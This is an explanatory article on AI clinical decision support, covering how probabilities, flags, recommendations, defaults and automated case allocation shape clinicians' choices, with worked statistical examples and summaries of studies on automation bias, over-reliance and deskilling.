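# AI decision support for clinicians: informing without steering, human control and the loss of skill

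## How AI decision support enters a clinical decision

A clinical decision support system is software that gives a clinician information, predictions or advice about a particular patient. Such systems predate the current wave of AI. *Artificial Intelligence-Supported Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support* (2025), a guide funded by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, defines clinical decision support as "digital tools used to help inform patient care decisions", which covers both pop-up reminders and programs that look for pneumonia on chest X-rays. The clinician usually makes the decision and is responsible for it, but researchers, hospitals and regulators disagree about how far the software's output already determines that decision.

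### The decision chain

A hypothetical 58-year-old man with type 2 diabetes sees his family doctor for a yearly check. Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina (diabetic retinopathy) and threaten his sight before he notices anything. A nurse photographs the back of both eyes. The system's first limit is that its model works only from recorded data, in this case the photographs. If the man tells the doctor that his vision blurred for an hour last week, the model doesn't receive that information.

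The model turns the photographs into an output, typically a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the likelihood of disease. The developer has already made choices that affect the man's result and that his doctor doesn't see: which photographs to train the model on, whose diagnosis to count as correct, and how high the number must be for the software to raise a flag.

The clinician sees the system's output as the display presents it. An output of 0.6 can appear as "60%", the word "positive", a red banner, a photograph with the suspicious spots circled, or a referral letter already filled in and waiting for her signature. She is unlikely to treat all five alike, even though the underlying number is the same.

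She then makes her own judgement, weighing the output against his blurred vision, his blood sugar over the years, the four-month wait at the eye clinic and perhaps her own look at the photographs. If she sees the output before the photographs, she looks at them with an answer in mind instead of forming her own opinion first. Automation bias can also set in at this step. This is the tendency to follow an automated output despite contrary evidence, or to miss what it failed to flag.

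Based on her judgement, the clinician orders a referral, a new photograph in twelve months, or nothing. Software can also influence this choice through the order form. If the referral box is already ticked, the patient is referred unless the clinician unticks it.

The last step is the outcome. The eye specialist finds treatable disease or a healthy retina, and the man keeps his sight or loses some of it. The doctor learns of a needless referral from the specialist's letter, but if the software missed the disease and she sent the man home, it may take years for anyone to find out. She therefore judges the software mostly by the patients it flagged.

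A laboratory test of the model covers only the data and the output. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a narrative review of AI and diagnostic reasoning, Sánchez (2026) argues for evaluating the clinician and the system together. Sánchez points out that a blood analyser supplies a value for the clinician to interpret, whereas AI decision support systems supply an interpretation, which enters the clinician's deliberation directly.

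### Sensitivity, specificity and predicted probability

Developers usually describe a system's accuracy by its sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom it flags, and its specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag. Sánchez cites a trial of retinopathy software in 900 people with diabetes, in which sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity 90.7%.

Suppose a clinic runs software with those figures on 1,000 patients, and suppose that 100 of them have retinopathy. (The 100 is an assumption for the sake of the example.)

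| | Has retinopathy | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software raises a flag | 87 | 84 | 171 |
| Software raises no flag | 13 | 816 | 829 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity and specificity come from reading down the columns: 87 of 100, and 816 of 900. But the doctor does not know which column her patient is in. She knows only the row, and along the top row 87 of 171 patients are ill, or 51%. Statisticians call this the positive predictive value, and it depends on how common the disease is (the prevalence) as well as on the software:

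positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

With the numbers above, that is 0.0872 ÷ (0.0872 + 0.0837), or 51%. In a clinic where only 20 patients in 1,000 have retinopathy, the figure drops to about 16%, so roughly five flags in six are false alarms, even though the software is no worse than before. A doctor who reads "87% sensitive" in the brochure and concludes that a flagged patient is 87% likely to have retinopathy is badly wrong in either clinic.

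The absence of a flag is much more informative. In the first clinic, 816 of the 829 unflagged patients (just over 98%) are healthy, while the other 13 go home with the disease.

A predicted probability is the model's estimate for one patient, whereas the 51% is an average over everyone flagged. Among those 171 people, the model may have placed some barely above the cut-off and others close to certainty, and a display that shows only "positive" hides that difference. Lowering the cut-off would catch some of the 13 missed cases but also cause more false alarms among healthy people. Where to set it depends on how many needless referrals are acceptable to save one eye. That judgment can't be made from the photographs alone, and often the developer or the hospital has made it before the patient arrives.

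To be useful, a predicted probability must be calibrated, meaning that of all the patients to whom the model gives 20%, about 20 in 100 turn out to have the disease. The model must also discriminate, giving higher probabilities to ill patients than to healthy ones. The common measure of discrimination is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen ill patient above a randomly chosen healthy one. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Sánchez describes a model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that was already in clinical use when independent researchers measured its AUC at 0.63, which is closer to a coin toss than most clinicians would guess from seeing its predictions on a hospital screen.

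### Informing, recommending, steering and automating

Four words describe what a system can do to the doctor's choice.

A system informs when it presents findings or a probability without naming a diagnosis or an action, for example by showing "Estimated probability of retinopathy: 60%" beside the photograph. It recommends when it names a diagnosis or an action, as in "Diabetic retinopathy" or "Refer to ophthalmology". A recommendation either takes into account or ignores factors that a probability leaves open, such as the cut-off, the length of the waiting list and how the patient feels about hospitals.

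Steering means changing a clinician's choice through the form, order or default of an output rather than the evidence it carries. A pre-ticked referral box steers, and a red banner or the order in which a screen lists five possible diagnoses may also steer. One can test for steering by keeping the evidence fixed, changing only the presentation, and seeing whether clinicians choose differently. A bare probability can steer if it is printed in red. A recommendation can steer too, but it need not if the doctor follows it because the evidence behind it is good. Steering can also be unintentional, because every screen has some order and some default.

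A system automates when it completes a step that used to need a clinician's judgement, with no clinician judging in between. The retinopathy software in the 900-person trial was of this type: it produced its result with no specialist reading the photographs at the point of care. In practice the border with recommending is less firm than it sounds, because a doctor who signs every suggested referral without looking has automated the decision herself, whatever the manual calls it. (Regulators draw legal lines of their own through the same territory.)

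### Three generations of support

The oldest kind of decision support runs on rules that people wrote by hand, such as "if the record shows X, display Y." One of the simplest is the prompt to order a mammogram for a woman over 40. Eric Poon, chief health information officer at Duke Health, used it as his example of an easy task in Tanner's (2026) report on a health conference, *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* A clinician can check such a prompt in seconds because she knows the rule and can see the patient's age.

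The second generation consists of models that learned from large collections of images or patient records, and in most cases nobody can state the rules they follow, which no person wrote. Some of the best evidence comes from breast screening. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women either to AI-supported reading of their mammograms or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read each one. Sánchez reports that radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard method, and that the reading workload fell by 44%. Because the additional findings could in principle all be harmless, the trial also counted interval cancers, which surface between screening rounds. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, which met the trial's standard for being no worse. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

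The third generation consists of large language models (LLMs), AI models trained on text that answer questions and write rationales in ordinary language. On OpenEvidence, an American platform, for example, a clinician types a question and reads a written answer. Earlier systems each did one job, such as reading mammograms, while an LLM accepts questions about almost anything. Its answer can mix findings, probabilities and advice in a single paragraph, which makes information harder to tell apart from recommendations than on a screen with a separate box for each.

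In an early trial of GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed, physicians with access to the model scored 76% on written diagnostic cases and physicians without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%, so most of its advantage did not carry over to the physicians who could use it. The trial, which Sánchez also reviews, used case descriptions rather than live patients.

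### How many clinicians use LLMs

The best figures for late 2026 come from OpenEvidence's own records. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital studied how about 950,000 US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners used the platform, and published the results in *JAMA* on 15 October 2026. According to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, monthly active users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Clinicians sent about 270 million queries in that period, and 51.9% of them concerned clinical decisions. Questions about treatment and management outnumbered those about diagnosis, which made up only 13.9%.

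*When the answer will be there* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026), a commentary on the study, reports that many questions concerned a field other than the clinician's own. The share ranged from 35% in the lowest specialty to 88% in emergency medicine. People look up what they do not know, so clinicians often ask about subjects in which they are least equipped to spot a wrong answer. The commentary also reports that physicians within ten years of graduation were the heaviest users relative to their share of the workforce. The study covers one platform in one country, and three of its authors work for the company. It measured use but did not check whether the answers were right or the patients did better.

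Surveys cover the profession more broadly but less precisely. For its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), the American Medical Association (AMA) asked 1,692 US physicians about AI of every kind in January and February 2026. The often quoted figure of 81% counts "awareness or use" and includes the 9% who were unsure which tools their practice offers. 72% had built at least one AI application into their practice, up from 48% in 2024. The most common use was summarizing medical research and standards of care, at 39%, three times the 2024 share, while 17% used AI for assistive diagnosis. In *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows*, Vaidya (2026) reports that by November, more than half of the physicians in a Doximity survey said they used AI daily. Doximity offers physicians its own AI tools, so this figure deserves some caution.

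British figures are lower and about a year older. According to Uppsala University's *One in Four UK GPs Now Using Generative AI in Clinical Practice* (2025), one in four general practitioners (GPs) used generative AI, which includes LLMs, in clinical practice, and 95% reported no formal training in it. Much of British GPs' AI use is clerical. Among 597 GPs who listed their tasks for the Nuffield Trust's *How are GPs using AI?*, 57% used AI tools for notes and documentation, and 28% used them to support clinical decisions.

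### Three questions

Many consultations now involve software, so the first question is whether its output leaves the choice to the clinician. A doctor who is formally allowed to overrule the system may have little practical opportunity to do so when it has already given an answer, ranked the alternatives and filled in the form.

An explanation is anything displayed beside an output to show why the system produced it, such as a heat map over a photograph, a set of similar cases or a written rationale. Explanations are meant to help a doctor accept good advice and reject bad advice, but there is already reason to doubt that they do. In *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies and found that explanations can raise clinicians' trust in the system, including their trust in wrong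 recommendations.

Another question is whether clinicians keep their own skills after years of AI assistance. Poon raised the possibility of deskilling, in which people who already have a skill become worse at using it unassisted. In the AMA survey, 88% of physicians were at least mildly concerned about skill loss, and those with less than ten years in practice were more concerned. At Poon's conference, Nabil Chehade, a surgeon at the MetroHealth System, offered a different view. He recalled fearing that colleagues trained on keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Tanner reports him saying that the technology then improved until many of those complications no longer required open surgery.

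## Information, risk estimates and recommendations: what each leaves to the clinician

How much of a decision is left to the clinician depends first on the kind of output the software gives. Suppose a 70-year-old woman comes to an emergency department with a swollen calf, twelve days after a hip operation. She may have a clot in a deep vein, which could break loose and block an artery in her lung. Blood thinners reduce that danger but can cause serious bleeding, and the scan that would confirm or rule out a clot isn't available until morning. The table lists six ways software could contribute to this decision, each leaving the doctor less to decide than the one before.

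| Form of output | Example | What the doctor still has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Organised patient data | "Left calf 3 cm wider than right. Hip operation 12 days ago." | How likely a clot is, and what to do |
| Probability | "Chance of a clot: 15%" | Whether 15% is enough to treat |
| Flag above a cut-off | "High risk of clot" | What to do about a risk that someone else has called high |
| Named recommendation | "Start a blood thinner" | Whether to agree |
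| Preset default | A prescription that goes to the pharmacy unless she deletes it | Whether to step in |
| Allocation of cases | Software that chooses which patients see a doctor and which see a nurse | Only the cases that reach her |

A hospital can turn a system's output into a recommendation without changing the software. *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025), a British white paper on decision support, warns against linking a diagnostic system directly to a protocol that prescribes a course of action. Once the two are linked, the diagnosis on the screen is in effect a recommendation, because the protocol specifies what to do about it.

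### The value judgement in a cut-off

To decide whether 15% is enough, the doctor has to compare two mistakes. She may give blood thinners to a woman who has no clot, or withhold them from a woman who has one. Call the harm of needless treatment H and the harm of a missed case M, counting in M only the harm that treatment would have prevented. If the probability of a clot is p, treating carries an expected harm of (1 − p) × H, and withholding treatment carries an expected harm of p × M. The two are equal at the treatment threshold, p*:

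p* = H ÷ (H + M)

Treating does less harm on average than not treating when the probability of a clot is above a threshold, p*. This threshold depends only on how bad a missed clot is relative to needless treatment, so the doctor doesn't need to put an absolute number on either harm. If a missed clot is 9 times as bad as needless treatment, p* is 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%. If it is 4 times as bad, p* is 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20%.

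Two hypothetical clinicians both accept the estimate of 15%, but Dr Khan holds the 9-to-1 view and Dr Reid the 4-to-1 view. If needless treatment does one unit of harm, both expect 0.85 units of harm from treating. Dr Khan expects 1.35 units from waiting, so she treats, while Dr Reid expects only 0.60, so she waits. Neither has made an error, and a better model would settle their disagreement only if it moved the estimate below 10% or above 20%.

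Suppose the tool instead replaces the probability with a flag that appears once the risk reaches 10%. Both doctors see "High risk of clot" and get the same prompt to treat. Whoever chose 10% has in effect judged a missed clot to be nine times as bad as needless treatment, but Dr Reid can't tell from the screen that the flag rests on a ratio she rejects. The developer may have picked 10% only to keep the number of alerts manageable, without choosing the ratio it implies.

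The right ratio can also differ from patient to patient. If the woman fell twice last month, a blood thinner is more dangerous for her, and p* goes up even though her chance of a clot is the same. Her own wishes count too. A single cut-off on the probability of a clot can't reflect any of this. (The formula has limits of its own: it needs a calibrated probability, and it assumes only two options. A scan tonight would be a third.)

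In *Owning Decisions*, a philosophical paper on responsibility, Zeiser (2024) calls a decision attributable to a person when it reflects that person's own value judgements. An attributability gap arises when a tool builds in values that the person has not endorsed and those values strongly affect the outcome. If Dr Reid treated because of the flag, she would sign the prescription and take any blame, but the value judgements behind the decision would be somebody else's. This problem is separate from over-reliance on faulty advice, because it would remain even if the software had every fact right.

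Zeiser considers several remedies. The software could show the values built into it so that the user can accept or reject them, or it could let her adjust them, for instance by setting her own cut-off. In medicine, however, adjustable cut-offs would mean that two women with the same risk and the same wishes got different treatment depending on who was on duty, and a hospital might reasonably prefer one agreed threshold. Zeiser's other remedy is to have the software describe the patient and leave the user to decide what to do.

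### The same advice as a flag and as an instruction

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2021 experiment that tested whether it matters if software describes a risk or prescribes an action. In the study, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts each read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line about a man in a mental health emergency. For each call, they chose whether to send medical help or call the police. They were told to call the police only if the man might turn violent.

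One group decided without AI. The others received advice from GPT-2, an early language model. The researchers had trained two versions of it, a biased one that suggested calling the police much more often for African-American or Muslim men, and an unbiased one that did not. Some participants saw the advice as a recommendation ("our model thinks you should call for police help"), and others saw a flag for risk of violence. Given the instructions, both implied the same action.

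The researchers measured the effect in odds ratios, where a ratio of 1 means that two groups have the same odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. Clinicians without AI showed no detectable bias. With biased recommendations, their odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men (95% confidence interval 1.06 to 2.25), and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary did not mention. With biased flags, the ratios were 1.12 and 0.79, and neither differed reliably from 1. The recommendations biased both clinicians and non-experts, so clinical experience did little to prevent the bias.

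This is close to a clean test of steering, because the model's suggestion changed in form but not in content. But the size of the difference is uncertain. For African-American men, the interval under flags ran from 0.76 to 1.65, which overlaps heavily with the interval under recommendations. The summaries also stated race explicitly, which may have made participants wary.

The flags also reduced the influence of the unbiased model. When it recommended calling the police, clinicians' odds of calling were 2.74 times as high as when it did not. When it only raised a flag, the odds were 1.57 times as high as when it raised none. Softer wording seems to weaken good advice as well as bad, so it's most attractive where the software is often wrong.

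### Recommendations under time pressure

Doctors who treat a badly injured child may have only minutes to decide whether the child needs a blood transfusion or brain surgery. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) designed two displays for this situation. One organised the findings as they came in, counted the abnormal ones and used colour to show changes in vital signs. The other did the same and, at the end of the case report, added a risk prediction and a recommendation on each of the two treatments.

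The researchers tested the displays online with 35 doctors and other trained providers from six US health systems. Each participant judged 12 cases based on real patients: three without AI, three with information only, and six with information and recommendations. Each case was a spoken report of about 90 seconds, after which participants had 30 more seconds to finish answering. The researchers simulated the AI to set its accuracy. Each participant was due to receive 12 recommendations, nine right and three wrong.

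The odds of a correct decision were 1.80 times as high with information and recommendations as without AI (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). With information alone they were 1.26 times as high (0.79 to 1.98), which could be due to chance. The experiment did not establish that adding recommendations is better than giving information alone, because the direct comparison of the two displays gave an odds ratio of 1.44 (0.96 to 2.14), which could also be due to chance.

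The timing of the answers is another reason for caution. In 134 of the 408 decisions with the recommendation display, participants answered and moved on before any recommendation appeared. The two displays worked the same way until then, yet the answers participants settled on during the spoken report were right 64% of the time with the recommendation display and 55% of the time with the information display. Part of this gap arises because participants who corrected a wrong answer after seeing the recommendation no longer count among the early answers. That is unlikely to explain the whole gap, so chance may have contributed to the recommendation display's lead.

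There is still a good case for recommendations, because a recommendation can contradict a doctor who has made up her mind too early, and a list of findings does not. In about half of all decisions, participants gave their first answer before they heard the child's examination findings. One emergency physician found a conflicting recommendation useful even when the AI was wrong, because "it forces me to stop and think". Participants switched from a wrong answer to the right one after a correct recommendation in 15 decisions, and switched to a wrong answer after an incorrect recommendation in two.

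Many emergency doctors also want an explicit recommendation. In a survey the team ran before designing the displays, 17 of 19 physicians thought that decision support should name the recommended intervention, and 15 wanted the probability. Another physician, shown a mock-up that labelled a patient "medium risk", asked, "is it recommended, or is it not?" A probability helps clinicians only if they have a threshold to compare it with, and few work one out in an emergency.

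The strongest argument for recommendations is accuracy. On these deliberately difficult cases, participants were right about 56% of the time without AI and about two-thirds of the time with recommendations. The recommendations themselves were right 75% of the time. A participant who followed every one would have done better than the group average. The researchers chose that 75% themselves, so it isn't evidence of how accurate real software is. But when a system does outperform a hospital's staff, withholding its recommendations to protect the doctor's choice may mean that some patients get the wrong treatment.

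But people in a hurry are also worse at correcting bad advice. In an earlier experiment that Mastrianni and colleagues review, participants who saw a risk prediction at the start of a task moved further away from wrong predictions when they had more time. The participants were laypeople predicting student performance, so the result may not carry over to trauma surgeons. A doctor with thirty seconds left can also hardly examine the basis of a recommendation, and her ability to do so matters under US rules on decision support software.

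Eighteen participants took the recommendations into account and twelve ignored them. A senior surgeon objected that "many of these decisions are based on values and not data", which is also Dr Reid's complaint about the flag.

### Recommendations when there is time to think

A recommendation can move decisions more easily in one direction than the other. CAMO-Net's *How AI decision support influences antibiotic prescribing* summarises an experiment that the research network ran with 42 clinicians from 23 UK hospitals. They read 12 cases of patients on intravenous antibiotics and decided whether each could switch to tablets. Switching early spares the patient the drip, but switching too early may leave an infection undertreated. For some cases the clinicians had only the usual material, and for others they also had recommendations from an AI model and from a program based on guidelines.

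In most cases the recommendations made little difference, and clinicians could spot and ignore incorrect ones. The exception was advice not to switch. In one case where both programs advised against switching, most clinicians who didn't see the recommendations chose to switch, while most who saw them did not. Across all 12 cases, clinicians were less likely to switch when they had decision support. Yet half the participants disagreed that the AI had changed their decisions.

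The effect was probably lopsided because clinicians were already cautious. A doctor who keeps a patient on the drip for another day rarely has to defend it, so advice to wait is easy to accept. If that's right, a system whose advice is equally accurate in both directions could still shift a hospital towards longer intravenous treatment. CAMO-Net says the results challenge worries about automation bias. That claim goes further than 12 written cases can support, since nobody in the experiment was tired or had a ward full of other patients.

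Lawton and colleagues, in the Shared CAIRE project behind their white paper, compared a wider range of arrangements. Specialists in diabetes and obstetrics held mock consultations with actors, using a simulated AI tool. The project had six models:

1. no AI
2. a recommendation without supporting information
3. relevant information without a recommendation
4. information together with a recommendation
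5. an AI that talks to the patient and agrees on a decision, which the clinician signs off or rejects
6. an AI that talks to the patient and then passes the conversation and its recommendations to the clinician, who sees the patient before a decision is made

Each clinician tried three of the six. In some scenarios, the researchers made the AI's advice conflict with clinical guidance. Clinicians generally preferred the third model. An obstetrician felt uncomfortable with the bare recommendation because it made things "very black and white when it's not a black and white decision". Others pointed out that the AI's advice didn't account for what the patient wanted or the trauma of her last delivery.

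On this basis, Lawton and colleagues advise that AI tools should give clinicians information but not recommendations until the UK reforms its product liability law. Their main reason is legal exposure. If a clinician rejects a recommendation and the patient comes to harm, she will have to justify herself, although she had no control over how the software reached its conclusion. They accept that this argument would weaken under a different law. The clinicians' preference is separate from the legal argument. It is evidence of what they find comfortable, which may differ from what makes them accurate. It also differs from the preference of the trauma physicians, who wanted clear recommendations. The setting probably explains much of the difference, since a diabetes specialist can go through the figures with her patient and a trauma surgeon usually can't.

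### When software allocates the work

A clinician must agree to a recommendation before it takes effect, whereas a default takes effect unless she changes it. When software allocates cases, she may never face the decision. The MASAI breast screening trial in Sweden used both defaults and software allocation.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes two procedures for reading mammograms. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every woman's mammograms. In the AI group, software first gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. The developers had scaled the scores so that about a tenth of examinations would receive each one, so a 9 shows how an examination ranks against others and does not mean a 90% chance of cancer. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to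 9, and two read those that scored 10.

Only 7.2% of examinations scored 10, so the software's score removed the second reader for more than nine in ten women. No radiologist made that decision case by case, though a radiologist reading alone could still send a difficult case to a meeting where two colleagues looked at it together. The boundary between 9 and 10 is a cut-off like the one for blood thinners, except that setting it means weighing the risk of a missed cancer against a radiologist's time.

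The default applied to the examinations with the highest scores, about 1% of the total. Radiologists had instructions to call the women examined back for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They called back only 38.9% of them, so here experienced readers overruled a strong default more often than they followed it.

The AI group had 76 more cancers detected than the comparison group, with 44% fewer readings and a similar number of false alarms (772 versus 765).

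The main risk of removing a reader is that more cancers are missed and appear before the next screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, compared the rates of these interval cancers with and without AI. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper limit, an 18% increase, was just within the 20% increase allowed by the trial's standard for "no worse". Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

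These are good results for a system that takes a decision away from clinicians. Some doubt remains about the benefit of finding the additional cancers. They included 23 more in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and in some women never would, and the trial did not measure overdiagnosis. The trial also tested only one company's software, with sixteen radiologists, most of them very experienced, in a programme that already calls back few women.

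MASAI can't show which part of the procedure produced the gain, because it tested all the parts together. The software allocated readers and also displayed its score while radiologists read the images. Hernström and colleagues call the intended effect a "beneficial bias", meaning that readers would dismiss doubtful findings more readily when the score was low and look harder when it was high. Marks on suspicious areas stayed hidden until the end of the reading, so that radiologists looked for themselves first.

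A similar influence can have mixed results. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence and artificial*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) had radiologists read 758 mammograms without AI, then again six weeks later with the AI's positive or negative verdict. The radiologists raised fewer false alarms when they saw the verdict, but they also caught a smaller share of the cancers. A designer who tries to improve readers' decisions by biasing them therefore has to check whether the decisions improved.

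### Whether any display is neutral

The case for giving clinicians only information assumes that information does not influence their judgement, which Zeiser disputes. Before software can describe anything, its developers must choose what to measure, whose data to collect and how to structure them, and those choices reflect values. The designers of the trauma display, for example, left out injuries that had no bearing on the two treatments and coloured the changes they thought important. One surgical resident worried that such a summary could put "emphasis on the wrong piece of information". Even a plain list can influence its reader through the order of its items. If every display influences its reader, a hospital that bans recommendations may only make the influence harder to notice.

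The premise is correct, but it doesn't make all displays equally bad, because influence comes in degrees. Zeiser treats ownership of a decision as a matter of degree too. Researchers can measure influence by changing only the display and counting how many decisions change. As a hypothetical example, if reversing a list of diagnoses changed 1 decision in 100 and a filled-in prescription changed 20, the hospital would have good reason to worry about the prescription and leave the list alone. Adam and colleagues compared a flag with a recommendation in this way. Asking clinicians whether a display influenced them is no substitute, since half of those in the antibiotic experiment reported no influence.

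Measurement has two weaknesses. It detects only the influence of features that somebody thought to vary, so it misses the effect of omitting a finding if the designers left it out of every version. It also shows how large an influence was, but not whether it was good. To judge that, researchers need to know the right answers, which in MASAI came from follow-up showing which women turned out to have cancer.

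Follow-up would show whether the woman with the swollen calf had a clot, but not whether it was right to treat her at a 15% chance, which depends on how one weighs a clot against a bleed. The display could at least state the weighting behind its advice: "Chance of a clot: 15%. Treatment advised above 10%, counting a missed clot as nine times as bad as needless treatment." Dr Reid would then see exactly where she disagrees, and Dr Khan would be no worse off for reading it.

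## How clinicians weigh a system's advice, right or wrong

A doctor has usually formed an opinion by the time she sees a system's output, and she has to decide how much the output should change it. In theory, this question has a correct answer, which provides a standard for judging what clinicians actually do.

### How far an output should move an opinion

In a hypothetical case, a man comes to his doctor with a fever and a cough. After talking to him and listening to his chest, she puts the chance of pneumonia at 20%. She orders a chest X-ray, and the software that reads it reports pneumonia. The software has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 90%.

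The calculation is easiest in odds. A 20% chance is odds of 0.20 ÷ 0.80, or 0.25. The software's result has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often that result occurs in people with the disease than in people without it. This software flags 85% of people with pneumonia and 10% of people without it, so the ratio is 8.5. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, then takes one multiplication:

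odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

If a doctor puts the chance of pneumonia at 20%, the odds are 0.25. A positive result with a likelihood ratio of 8.5 raises the odds to 0.25 × 8.5 = 2.125, which is a probability of 2.125 ÷ 3.125, or 68%. If the software had reported no pneumonia, the ratio would have been 0.15 ÷ 0.90, or about 0.17, and the chance would have dropped to 4%. A doctor who stays near 20% after the positive result gives the software too little weight, and one who jumps to 85% gives it too much.

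The multiplication is valid only if her opinion and the software's result rest on separate evidence. Suppose she had looked at the X-ray before forming her opinion. One in ten patients like this man has pneumonia, and a faint shadow at the base of the lung made her raise her estimate from 10% to 20%. The software read the same X-ray, and the shadow may have triggered its flag too. She now needs the likelihood ratio for patients who have a shadow like this one. If the software flags 90% of those who have pneumonia and 30% of those who don't, the ratio is 3, the odds come to 0.75, and the chance of pneumonia is 43%. If she used 8.5 instead, she would count the shadow twice. If the software reacts only to the shadow, it flags every patient who has one, so the ratio is 1 and she should stay at 20%.

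The manual gives the 8.5 but not the 3. No manufacturer could print the 3, because it depends on what this particular doctor notices in an X-ray. She has to guess how much of the software's evidence she has already used in her own reading.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance as rates

In practice few clinicians calculate anything, and most advice ends up accepted or rejected. Researchers can then count two kinds of mistake:

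over-reliance rate = wrong advice accepted ÷ all wrong advice given

under-reliance rate = right advice rejected ÷ all right advice given

Describing how someone uses a system requires both the under-reliance rate and the over-reliance rate. A doctor who accepts all of the system's advice has an under-reliance rate of zero but an over-reliance rate of 100%.

When software is usually right, clinicians also have more chances to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. Suppose it answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 900 right. A doctor who reviews its answers catches half of the 100 errors and rejects a tenth of the correct answers, which leaves her with 810 + 50 = 860 correct. That may well be better than she would have done alone, but it is worse than the software's 900. Even if she caught all 100 errors, she would do no better than the software if she also rejected 100 of its 900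 correct answers, or one in nine. This break-even point falls as the software becomes more accurate, reaching one in nineteen when it is right 95% of the time.

A doctor who accepts wrong advice might have made the same mistake without it. The more informative experiments therefore record the doctor's own answer before showing the advice, and focus on the cases where the advice contradicted it.

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) defines two kinds of error that automation bias can produce. In an error of commission, the clinician follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, for example by sending a healthy patient for surgery after a false alarm. In an error of omission, she fails to act because the system did not prompt her, for example when a radiologist overlooks a tumour because the software did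 not mark it.

### When the advice is wrong

Errors of commission are older than modern AI. Electrocardiogram machines have long printed a diagnosis at the top of the page. *Black Box Warning*, an article on LLMs in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of printouts that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary heart rhythm and anti-clotting drugs.

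In the best-known experiment with AI advice, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that appeared to be from an AI system, but the researchers had written the suggestions themselves. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

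Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the system's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones.

The experiment can't show how much of the gap between 80% and 20% bad advice caused, although people often quote the numbers as if it did. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers acknowledged having no comparison with reading without AI, so radiologists might have misjudged some of the mammograms with wrong suggestions anyway. The system's error rate of 12 in 40 was also far above that of systems in clinical use, as Sánchez notes, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. The gap is still too large to put down to a few hard cases. It is good evidence that radiologists can be led astray, but not of how often this will happen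 in a hospital.

In the Swedish study *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025), 259 primary care doctors and medical students looked at 21 photographs of eardrums. They had 30 seconds per photograph to choose between a normal eardrum, an acute infection, and fluid behind the eardrum without acute infection. They then went through the same photographs again in a new order, this time with percentages that supposedly came from an AI. One of the researchers had made up the percentages so that they favoured the right diagnosis for 18 photographs and a wrong one for three.

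Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 75%, but it fell from 41% to 25% on the three photographs with wrong advice. Participants' average confidence on those three stayed at 3.2 out of 6.

The researchers recorded each participant's diagnosis before and after the advice, so an over-reliance rate can be calculated. On 322 occasions, a participant had the right diagnosis and then saw wrong advice. In 174 of these (54%), the participant changed to a wrong diagnosis. Some of those changes probably had nothing to do with the AI, since participants also switched to a wrong answer on 284 (9%) of the 3,132 occasions when the AI agreed with their right one. People who see a blurry eardrum twice don't always give the same diagnosis, and the three photographs with wrong advice were harder than the rest, so this background rate of switching was probably higher for them. Even allowing for that, the advice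 would still account for a large share of the 54%.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial, run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, that tested whether bad advice from an LLM would mislead physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on LLMs. The course covered how to evaluate LLM output critically. The 44 participants had 75 minutes for six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Half of the physicians had the model's original recommendations. The other half had versions in which the researchers had inserted serious errors in three of the six cases.

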